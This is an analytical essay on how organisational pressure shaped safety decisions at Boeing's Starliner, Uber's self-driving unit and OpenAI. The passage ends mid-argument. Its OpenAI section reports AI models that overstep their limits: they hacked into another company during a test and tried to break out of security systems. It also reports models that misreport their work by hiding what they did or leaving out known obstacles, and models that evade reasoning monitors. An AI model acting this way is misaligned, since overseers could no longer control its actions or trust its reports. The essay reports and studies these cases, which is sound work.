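The two companies had agreed to be ready by 2017. SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried astronauts in 2020 and soon flew them routinely, while Boeing fell further behind. Boeing (2021) announced a $185 million loss on the program when its second test flight was delayed until the next year. SpaceNews reported further losses of $125 million and $250 million for the second and third quarters of 2024, and total losses passed $2 billion in 2025. The fixed price was somewhat flexible. In 2019 the inspector general questioned $187 million in extra payments that NASA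 had made to speed up Boeing's work. But Boeing still had a financial reason to avoid another test flight, whether or not it thought anyone might cancel the program.

SpaceX's success also weakened Starliner's position. NASA could manage without Starliner as long as Dragon kept flying, and the International Space Station's planned retirement around 2030 left only a few years to use a second capsule.

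### Thruster failures on the uncrewed flights

Boeing first launched Starliner, without a crew, in December 2019. A timing error made the capsule fire its thrusters too much. Ten of them failed, and the capsule used so much propellant that it could not reach the International Space Station. NASA classified the flight as a "high-visibility close call". In August 2021 engineers called off a second launch because 13 valves had stuck shut in the service module, the section behind the cabin that holds most of the thrusters. Starliner reached the station in May 2022, but three thrusters failed during the flight (NASASpaceflight, 2026).

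Before Starliner's first flight, early testing suggested that its thrusters could get hotter than the limits of their *qualification*, the tests that spacecraft parts must pass to show they work in the conditions they will meet in space. NASA nevertheless accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, the investigators wrote that NASA did so without solving the heat problem, "effectively mischaracterizing the severity and operational impact of the thermal risks".

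NASA let Starliner fly with a crew before it had met the qualification requirement for flight. This is the clearest departure from a safety step in this case, but it isn't clear that NASA did it to save the program. Starliner had landed safely after thruster failures on both uncrewed flights, which could have made the fault seem less serious, just as safe landings had made the shuttle's foam loss seem less serious. Jared Isaacman, who became head of NASA in December 2025, later said that the inquiries into Starliner's uncrewed flights had often stopped at a fault's immediate cause or accepted the fault as unexplained. Managers who relied on those inquiries may have sincerely underestimated the danger.

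### The approach to the station

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off on June 5, 2024, for a mission of eight to 14 days. Engineers had already found leaks of helium, which pressurises the propulsion system. During the mission, seven of the service module's eight helium manifolds leaked, according to SpaceQ (2026).

As Starliner approached the station, its fault-detection software shut off five thrusters, leaving it unable to move forward and less able to turn. The investigators thought that the propellant had probably started to vaporise, that a Teflon part had bulged inside some valves and restricted the flow, and that the firings commanded by the guidance system had added to the strain. Controllers and crew got four of the five thrusters working again, and Starliner docked.

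The investigators praised the decision to dock, because backing away for another attempt or heading straight home could have made the thrusters worse and put the crew in more danger. They also described a flaw in the system that fires to bring the capsule out of orbit. The system was supposed to keep working after two failures, but it could not. The flaw dated from early in development, and engineers found it only while preparing for this launch.

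### The argument over the return

Engineers spent the summer firing Starliner's thrusters in orbit and testing others on the ground to find out whether the failures would recur on the way home. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, later described two conflicting approaches. One was to treat Starliner as safe for the crew's return, and the other was to rule it out and plan on a Dragon or a Soyuz until engineers could show that the failures would not happen again. The article *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* quotes Precourt as saying that many staff thought "the sole objective" was to find a way to bring the crew back on Starliner.

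Some of the people the investigators interviewed felt that NASA had to prove Starliner unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. The difference mattered because the tests never settled whether the capsule was safe. If the evidence stays unclear, the crew flies on Starliner under the first standard but not under the second.

The investigators based their account of the program's management on 66 interviews. Meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case one decided the crew's return. Technical teams said they had too little time to study the data. Some interviewees thought managers at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew program, which ran the contracts, were lobbying for the capsule when they presented results. One compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". Another described "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Witnesses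 also described yelling, and colleagues berating safety engineers with their microphones muted, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026).

Research on threat rigidity describes threatened groups that unite and stop voicing disagreement. Here people disagreed loudly, perhaps because much of the disagreement came from outside the threatened group. NASA teams outside the commercial crew program felt shut out of important decisions, but Precourt said that some of them took part in the decision and disagreed with the program.

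In August NASA decided to send Starliner home without the astronauts because it could not be sure about the thrusters. The capsule landed safely in New Mexico in September. On the way down a thruster in the crew module failed, probably from corrosion, a different fault from the one engineers had been debating. According to the investigators' report, losing the one remaining backup for that direction of control would have killed anyone on board. NASA hadn't foreseen this failure, but the chance of such surprises was a good reason to be cautious with a propulsion system that nobody fully understood. Wilmore and Williams came home on a Dragon in March 2025, after 286 days.

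### What the investigators found and what Isaacman added

NASA first let the commercial crew program investigate itself, according to Wattles's CNN article *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*. An independent team took over in February 2025 and finished that November. Isaacman published the team's report on February 19, 2026, with many technical details blacked out.

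The team named three root causes. NASA had taken a hands-off approach, so it knew too little about the spacecraft. Boeing's poor systems engineering had let the thrusters operate outside their qualified range. And the commercial crew program had accepted greater risk because it was determined to have two successful providers.

Isaacman also sent NASA's staff a four-page letter, which went further than the report in places. News coverage often ran the two together.

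| Subject | Investigators' report | Isaacman's statements |
|---|---|---|
| Launch dates | In the five years before the flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch | More than 30 scheduled launch attempts caused schedule pressure and "decision fatigue" |
| Attitude to risk | Others saw leaders at Boeing and the commercial crew program as too tolerant of risk and dismissive of dissent | Witness statements reflected a belief that the program's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched" |
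| Two providers | The goal led the program to accept more risk | The goal influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the flight |
| Mishap classification | NASA should classify the flight as a Type A mishap | Concern for the program's reputation had influenced the failure to do so earlier |

Those 41 months, about two-thirds of the period, help explain how repeated delays could fail to make the flight safer. The report's summary linked always being close to launch with stress, fatigue and a "restrictive" effort to reduce risk. If a launch always seems less than six months away, nobody is likely to start a redesign that would take a year, even if the launch turns out to be three years away.

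Isaacman had not worked at NASA during the flight and had little to lose by criticising those who had. He had also flown on Dragon twice as a private astronaut, so his harsher judgments deserve somewhat less weight than the interviews. Still, his remark about managers who could succeed only if Starliner launched summarised witness statements, and the third root cause is a milder version of the same point.

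### The late mishap classification

Type A is NASA's most serious mishap category. It covers the loss of a crewed spacecraft, most unexpected departures from controlled flight, and any failure that costs at least $2 million. Isaacman said Starliner had passed the cost threshold by a factor of 100. He also stressed that the flight was not comparable to Challenger and Columbia just because it was in the same category.

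After the docking, NASA declared neither a mishap nor a close call, although it had declared a close call for the first uncrewed flight. A declaration would have given NASA's safety office responsibility for the investigation and brought in people from outside the program. Without one, the people who most wanted Starliner to succeed kept more control. The safety panel thought a declaration would also have made clearer who was deciding how the crew should return.

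NASA OIG's June 2026 audit, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, found that NASA had taken 21 months to classify the flight. The audit attributed the delay to ambiguous rules, while Isaacman blamed worry about the program's reputation. Both explanations could be right, since an ambiguous rule lets managers choose the reading that suits their program.

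### How much the program's survival mattered

The evidence is weaker for the launch than for what came after it. Isaacman said in NASA's press release that the two-provider goal had influenced decisions "especially during and immediately after the mission". The inspector general's audit gave other reasons for the poor preparation: NASA was overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience, accepted unrealistic schedules, and never used its contractual right to see data on failures in Boeing's flight simulator. Howell (2026), in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*, quotes the auditors on the "pressure to adhere to this aggressive schedule". These problems could also have occurred if everyone had expected the program to survive.

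NASA's position was also unusual. The customer is normally the party that might cancel, which gives it a reason to examine the product closely. But NASA badly wanted to keep its second supplier, and dropping Starliner would have counted as a failure for some of its managers too, so they had much the same interest in a successful flight as Boeing did.

The August decision went against that interest, and several circumstances made it easier. The astronauts were safe on the station and could wait. Officials outside the program could disagree with it, which is some evidence for separating safety decisions from program management. NASA's two-provider policy, which had made managers too keen to fly Starliner, also gave the crew another way home. If Starliner had been NASA's only crew vehicle, sending it back empty would have meant asking Russia for seats or leaving the crew without a ride for much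 longer.

The choice did not end the program either. Boeing got its capsule back, along with data from the descent, and NASA kept the contract. In early 2025 the safety panel commended NASA's handling of the mission, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. The panel had not yet seen the investigators' interviews, so its praise is better evidence about the final decision than about the meetings that led to it.

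### Boeing's response and the next flight

Boeing thanked NASA for the investigation and said it had made "substantial progress" on the technical faults and "significant cultural changes" in its team. It did not answer the criticisms of its leaders. Its new chief executive had promised in October 2024 not to walk away from troubled programs such as Starliner.

NASA shrank the program in November 2025. The original contract included six operational flights after the crewed test, and the revised one included one cargo-only flight and three crewed flights, with options for two more. Isaacman said after the report that no crew would fly until engineers understood and corrected the causes of the failures and fully qualified the propulsion system. As of March 2026 the helium leaks and thruster failures were still unresolved. The inspector general questioned $127.9 million that NASA had paid Boeing,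 partly because NASA had authorised flights that might never happen. NASA agreed to the inspector general's recommendation to delay payments until Starliner was certified to carry astronauts.

On September 28, 2026, NASA and Boeing announced plans for an uncrewed Starliner flight in December or January and a crewed one in mid-2028. Boeing is replacing the valves in all 12 of the crew module's thrusters and redesigning the valve parts that failed in the service module (Spaceflight Now, *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year*, 2026). NASA also wants more crewed missions and a new rocket for the capsule (Dodson, *NASA, Boeing Share Update on Commercial Starliner Development Plans*, 2026). By late October the spacecraft for the uncrewed flight was fully assembled, with a launch planned for January 2027 (Emily B, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*,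 2026). NASA will test the repaired thrusters in space before putting anyone on board, a step it did not take after three thrusters failed in 2022.

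## Uber's self-driving cars before the 2018 Tempe death

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. She was probably the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. People who worked in Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), later said that its leaders had spent the months before the crash worrying that Uber would close the unit. During those months the cars were running without three safeguards that might have saved her. Uber gave other reasons for running without them, so the link to the threat of closure depends mostly on what unnamed employees told reporters.

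### The new chief executive and the planned ride

Uber set up ATG in 2015, hoping eventually to carry passengers without paying drivers. By 2018 the unit had more than 1,000 staff and was losing $100 million to $200 million a quarter. Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in August 2017, considered shutting it down, according to a New York Times story quoted by Boing Boing (2018).

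It is not clear when he changed his mind. That story, from March 2018, says only that he became convinced that ATG mattered to Uber's long-term prospects. A later Times article, retold in ABC15's *Uber's vision for self-driving cars unclear after pedestrian death in Arizona*, says a leadership summit in Pittsburgh won him over just days before the crash. If so, the threat lasted through autumn 2017, when ATG made its best-documented safety changes. But he had already told a conference in 2017 that having its own self-driving technology was a "huge advantage" for Uber.

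Khosrowshahi planned to visit the Phoenix area in April 2018. The Arizona team wanted to give him a ride in which nobody had to take over from the computer, even in tricky situations. Staff called it "Dara's ride", according to Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees that autumn and saw internal emails. These employees said ATG's leaders feared that he would cancel the project and end their jobs, some of which paid about $1 million a year. ATG was also preparing a public demonstration for the end of 2018, when it hoped to start a self-driving car service in Arizona.

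Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* that in March 2018 ATG, Uber's self-driving unit, was struggling to meet its target of 13 miles between interventions by the human operator. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles between interventions, and General Motors' Cruise reported 1,250.

These figures are only roughly comparable. Lee (2018) pointed out that Uber's came from Arizona and the others from California. Google's earlier reports to California also left out thousands of routine interventions a year, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. But even if only one in ten of Uber's interventions was serious enough for Waymo to count, Waymo's cars would still have gone about 43 times as far between such interventions as Uber's.

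The target also suggests how hard the ride would have been. One of ATG's test routes in Tempe was an 11.2-mile loop. If interventions came at random, once every 13 miles on average, a car had about a 42% chance of completing the loop without one.

### The three missing safeguards

Most of the technical detail comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The table combines this detail with Business Insider's reporting.

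| Safeguard | What ATG did | When | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second operator | Put one person in each car instead of two | September–October 2017 | A new tablet let one person do both jobs, so ATG could run more cars |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving | Unknown | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands |
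| Hard braking by Uber's system | Delayed it for a second, then allowed only braking within set limits that would prevent a crash | Probably November 2017 | False alarms could cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres |

Until Uber removed the role in late 2017, a second operator sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber told CityLab (2018) that this person had never been responsible for safety and that staff could make the notes later from the car's logs. Two former operators disagreed, saying that a companion helped the driver stay alert. One added that the second operator also watched the pavements for people about to step out. Some employees objected to the change at the time, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018). Removing the second operator also gave the driver a reason to look away from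 the road, because the driver now had to use the tablet.

Uber's reason for switching off the factory braking is more believable because Volvo confirmed it. The test car may have been designed that way from the start. If so, ATG did not drop this safeguard in response to Khosrowshahi, although it could have looked harder for a way to keep it.

In November 2017 the product team at ATG, Uber's self-driving unit, set a goal of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, such as the car jerking or braking too hard, for the year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. They argued that sudden moves could endanger other drivers and that the operator would deal with any real hazard. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

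NTSB did not date the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", but the November email probably describes the same change or an early version of it. The engineers' worry was reasonable, since in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving cars between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. NTSB did not say how many of these followed sudden braking. But the engineers' solution relied on an alert operator, and ATG had just removed the person who helped keep the operator alert.

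### The last six seconds

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then driving along the next lane |
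| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a newly detected object and could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road. ATG also had not programmed it to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a likely goal for a pedestrian, even though its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators trained for people crossing there and regularly encountered them.

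The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the one-second delay began. When the delay ended, the software sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The limit on braking may have mattered as much as the delay. Judging by its recorded speeds, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency. It needed about 87 feet to stop under ATG's braking limit, but only about 68 feet with the hardest braking possible on that road. These estimates ignore the time brakes take to reach full force, so immediate full braking might only have reduced the speed of the impact.

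Volvo's factory braking system might have done better. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with the system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result, but in an independent British test on a closed course, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

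### What the safety board blamed

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car, streaming a television show on her phone. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named her distraction as the probable cause.

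Visual Expert, a website on human factors, argues that this conclusion contradicts NTSB's own analysis. NTSB had cited decades of research showing that people are bad at monitoring a machine that usually works, and it called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of this. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Her choice to watch a show still matters, but ATG should have expected some operators to stop paying attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. Even so, supervisors rarely checked the video of operators, and NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash.

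The NTSB listed ATG's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against inattention as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. ATG had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations managed safety despite having no experience in safety management. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs.

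A few days before the crash, a lead safety driver emailed ATG's head, Eric Meyhofer, a long list of complaints about how the unit ran its testing. Several employees told Business Insider that Meyhofer had been growing frustrated with people he saw as naysayers. He had little time to act on the email, but the unit's problem seems to have been ignoring bad news (the deaf effect) as much as hiding it.

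### Whether fear of closure caused the changes

Khosrowshahi had the power to close ATG, and its leaders apparently knew he was considering it. This makes the threat more definite than the worry about Starliner's future, although the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

The link between fear of closure and the safety changes is weaker. The NTSB did not list fear of closure among the causes of the crash. The strongest evidence for a link is that the engineers turned off hard braking two days after the product team set a goal that counted hard braking as a failure. One employee pointed out that gentler responses would also produce a smoother ride. But the goal was for the public demonstration at the end of the year, not for Khosrowshahi's ride, and the engineers gave safety as the reason for the change in their email. They also restored some hard swerving within weeks, which they would have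 had little reason to do if they only wanted a comfortable ride.

Employees disagreed about what had happened. Some believed that ATG's leaders wanted to make Khosrowshahi think the car was more advanced than it was. Others blamed confusion, saying one team often didn't know that another had disabled a feature. One former engineer blamed the bonuses offered for reaching milestones quickly. Uber said only a few people could earn them.

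Removing the second operator let ATG drive more miles with the same staff, but it did not make the ride smoother. The extra miles were useful for catching up with Waymo whether or not anyone planned to close the unit. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, suggested instead that ATG dropped the second person because the tests were going so well. This is hard to reconcile with the team's struggle to reach 13 miles between interventions, but managers who saw few serious crashes could still have become overconfident.

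Uber was also in a hurry long before Khosrowshahi arrived. In 2016 it tested self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, and some ran red lights. Uber first blamed a human driver, although the self-driving system was at fault. Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive, called self-driving cars an "existential threat" to the ride-hailing business. He was worried about rivals' cars, so this was competitive pressure, although it concerned the whole company's survival.

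The fear of closure therefore probably strengthened an existing habit of rushing, much as research on threat rigidity would predict. It gave ATG's leaders another reason to want a smooth ride soon and may have made them less willing to listen to objections. But ATG might well have removed the second operator and limited hard braking even if the chief executive had promised to keep the unit open.

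### Testing after the crash and the sale of the unit

Uber stopped all its self-driving tests on public roads the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there, and in May Uber closed its Arizona operation and laid off 300 test drivers, Fortune (2018) reported. By August Uber's executives were arguing over whether to sell ATG, and the threat to the unit was more serious than before the crash.

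Yet ATG became more careful. It resumed self-driving on public roads on December 20, 2018, but only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters and at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. ATG hired experienced safety managers and put them in a department separate from the development and testing teams. Any employee could now ask to halt testing on safety grounds.

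ATG also restored the other two safeguards. It moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should control the brakes, so the two systems could run together. The original conflict was real, but engineers solved it within nine months once they had a strong enough reason to try. ATG removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed. In a simulation by ATG, its September 2018 software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time.

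The crash changed what ATG had to do to survive, because another death would probably have ended the unit and Uber needed Pennsylvania's permission to resume testing. But ATG was still under pressure to impress people. In September 2018 its senior managers heard at a meeting that they needed "to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019".

In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, another self-driving company. The leaders' fear for the unit had been reasonable, even if in early 2018 Khosrowshahi meant to keep it. By 2026 he was planning for Uber to service self-driving cars that other companies owned, according to Semafor's *Uber’s $1 trillion plan for the post-driver world* (2026).

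Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber over Herzberg's death. In 2020 they charged Vasquez, the car's operator, with negligent homicide, according to techyes' *Uber self driving crash fatal arizona update*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. In the release model, a team has less reason to gamble when it bears more of the harm, but here the criminal penalty went to Vasquez, who had not made the decisions to limit the car's braking or to send her out alone.

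## OpenAI: two hurried launches and one cancelled release

Uber's self-driving unit had a rival far ahead of it and an owner who might close it, so it is hard to say which made its leaders hurry. OpenAI also had strong rivals when it made three release decisions between 2024 and 2026, but nobody was about to shut it down. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025 under pressure from Google, and both times some staff thought it was moving too fast. In September 2026 it scrapped a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in safety tests.

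### GPT-4o and the one-week evaluation

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that could handle text, images and speech, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. In July The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that safety staff had felt pressured to rush their tests to meet it. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

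These tests came from the Preparedness Framework, a set of rules OpenAI had adopted the previous December. They were meant to check whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. A member of the team that ran them told the Post that the team had finished in a single week, which this person thought was enough time but not the best way to do the tests. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for staff but that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process". It also held back the new voice feature, which reached its first users at the end of July.

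The Wall Street Journal gave a slightly different account that September. It reported that safety staff had nine days to do more testing than first planned, and that they worked 20-hour days without time to check their results. Early data suggested that GPT-4o was safe enough to release. After the launch, further analysis found that the model was more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed.

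OpenAI published the model's system card, its safety report, in August, nearly three months after the launch. In it, OpenAI rated the risk from persuasion as "medium", the highest level at which its framework permitted release. If that rating was right, OpenAI would probably still have released the model after slower testing, but it would have known about the risk before millions of people were using the model.

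According to the reports, staff compressed tests, but it isn't clear that anyone dropped one. The reports also don't give the length of the original schedule. OpenAI had said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in 2023, but that work covered much more than the evaluation that took a week in 2024.

Some of the missing detail comes from allegations in lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the GPT-4o launch forward to beat Google, squeezed months of planned testing into a week, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Seven lawsuits filed that November made similar claims. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death.

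Proof that Altman moved the date and overruled safety staff would make this a much clearer case of a company shortening safety work because of competition, but it would not show that the lost weeks caused the harm described in the lawsuits. The framework's tests covered weapons, hacking, persuasion and models acting autonomously, so longer testing might have revealed little about how GPT-4o would talk to a distressed teenager over several months.

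### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

On November 18, 2025, Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. At the start of December, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising and AI agents for health and shopping. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, about ten days after the memo and a month after its previous model, GPT-5.1.

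The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for a delay to improve the model. This is a weaker complaint than the one about GPT-4o, because they were not asking for more safety tests. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the model had been in development for months and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week. Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI could have started work on the model long before its rival's success and still hurried the last few weeks.

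This time the system card came out on the same day as the model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety measures as "largely the same" as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI had tested the model for harmful content, resistance to misuse, made-up facts and deception, and had repeated its Preparedness evaluations. It treated GPT-5.2 as high-risk in biology and chemistry, but not in hacking or AI research, and applied stronger safeguards for the biological and chemical risks.

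In a sample based on real use, the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before it answers deceived users in 1.6% of cases, compared with 7.7% for its predecessor. But it was more likely than its predecessor to make up an answer when testers asked about a missing image and demanded a strict format.

Reusing safeguards from a model released a month earlier is a legitimate way to save time, as long as the new model behaves much like the old one. The card supports that assumption fairly well. It can't show what the staff who wanted a delay would have found if they had gotten one, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI removed a safety test in response to Gemini 3.

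### The clause about rivals

By then OpenAI had a written rule on when competition could justify weaker safeguards. A clause added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 lets it relax its safeguard requirements in an area such as hacking or biological weapons if a rival releases a high-risk system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

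Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 50%. The argument for the clause is that many attackers will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's stricter safeguards will prevent less harm than before while still annoying legitimate users. But OpenAI could then weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 70% of attempts and still be more careful than the rival. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would determine how far the others could weaken their safeguards.

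The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. The requirement to announce any change is probably more useful, because outsiders can at least check whether OpenAI has announced a change and dispute its reasons. Anthropic also revised its safety policy in 2026, partly with its competitors in mind.

The clause did not exist when OpenAI released GPT-4o, and OpenAI did not invoke it for GPT-5.2. The clause shows that the company has considered lowering its standards in response to a rival, but not that it has done so.

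### The slowdown before GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of their hacking ability, AI models planned and carried out a cyberattack without human direction, breaking into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI changed how it launched models after this incident.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve security, monitoring and the standards a model had to meet. Its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was not involved in the attack, but on August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its safety tests and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

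Under the framework, a critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that Astra was the company's first model to reach this level. At this level, OpenAI must guard against criminals using the model and against the model doing damage that nobody asked for. Because the second danger exists during development as well as after release, OpenAI kept larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold until stricter requirements were in place. It restarted the main run on August 28.

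OpenAI built a test from the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model would try to break into the surrounding security systems when its assigned task was very hard. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the most likely to do what people wanted and stay within its permissions.

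OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3 and planned to give paying customers access in the following days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Its main competitor, Anthropic, had not slowed down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that days before OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures made one unnecessary. Under the race model described earlier, we would expect OpenAI to cut its precautions in this position, particularly because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

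In July 2025 OpenAI had also delayed its open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run, for the second time that summer. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* quotes Altman as saying that the company needed to run more safety tests and did not know how long they would take. OpenAI could not withdraw the model once people had downloaded it, so it had an unusually strong reason to wait. The delay came between the hurried launches of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so the company's record was already mixed before 2026.

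### The decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI meant to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and might have announced it at its developer conference on September 29. On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

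Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the new model had become more deceptive about its work, sometimes hiding what it had or had not done, and more willing to exceed its instructions. According to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026), the model would carry on without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

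These faults may have been hard to separate from what made the model useful. Jain said the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). An agent that keeps trying after a failure gets more done, but it may also try something its user never allowed.

The cancelled model might still have behaved better than the models OpenAI was selling in the summer. Jain compared it with GPT-6 Astra, which had done very well on tests of staying within its permissions, so the cancelled model could have been worse than Astra and still better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", not how far short it fell. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, supported the cancellation but pointed out that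 the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

This was a firmer release gate than the one for GPT-2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published 25 days before the cancellation, already included tests of deception and of obeying restrictions, as well as evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. So OpenAI did not need to invent new kinds of test to justify stopping, but outsiders still could not see what score the next model needed for release.

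Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He also wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem might not remove its cause.

### What OpenAI released next

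The next day, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model in the same series. In *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, OpenAI promised nearly the ability of GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. Schenck (2026) called it the first of the 6.1 series to reach the public in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*. The safety report for a third member of the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, came out on October 26.

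OpenAI's next flagship was GPT-6.2 Astra, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so its customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer than planned for a better flagship.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This resembles one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

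OpenAI evidently had no rule that a new model must be at least as honest as the last one in every respect. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse than GPT-6.2 Astra, or OpenAI may have found its combination of deception and overstepping unacceptable. Without comparable scores for the two models, we can't rule out that the company had become less strict by November. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI safety reports in detail, thought GPT-6 Astra was already badly misaligned. He also argued that similar scores can hide a growing danger, because capable models face harder situations and may behave better when they know they are in a test.

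### Why OpenAI stopped this time

The three decisions differed in several ways that could explain the cancellation.

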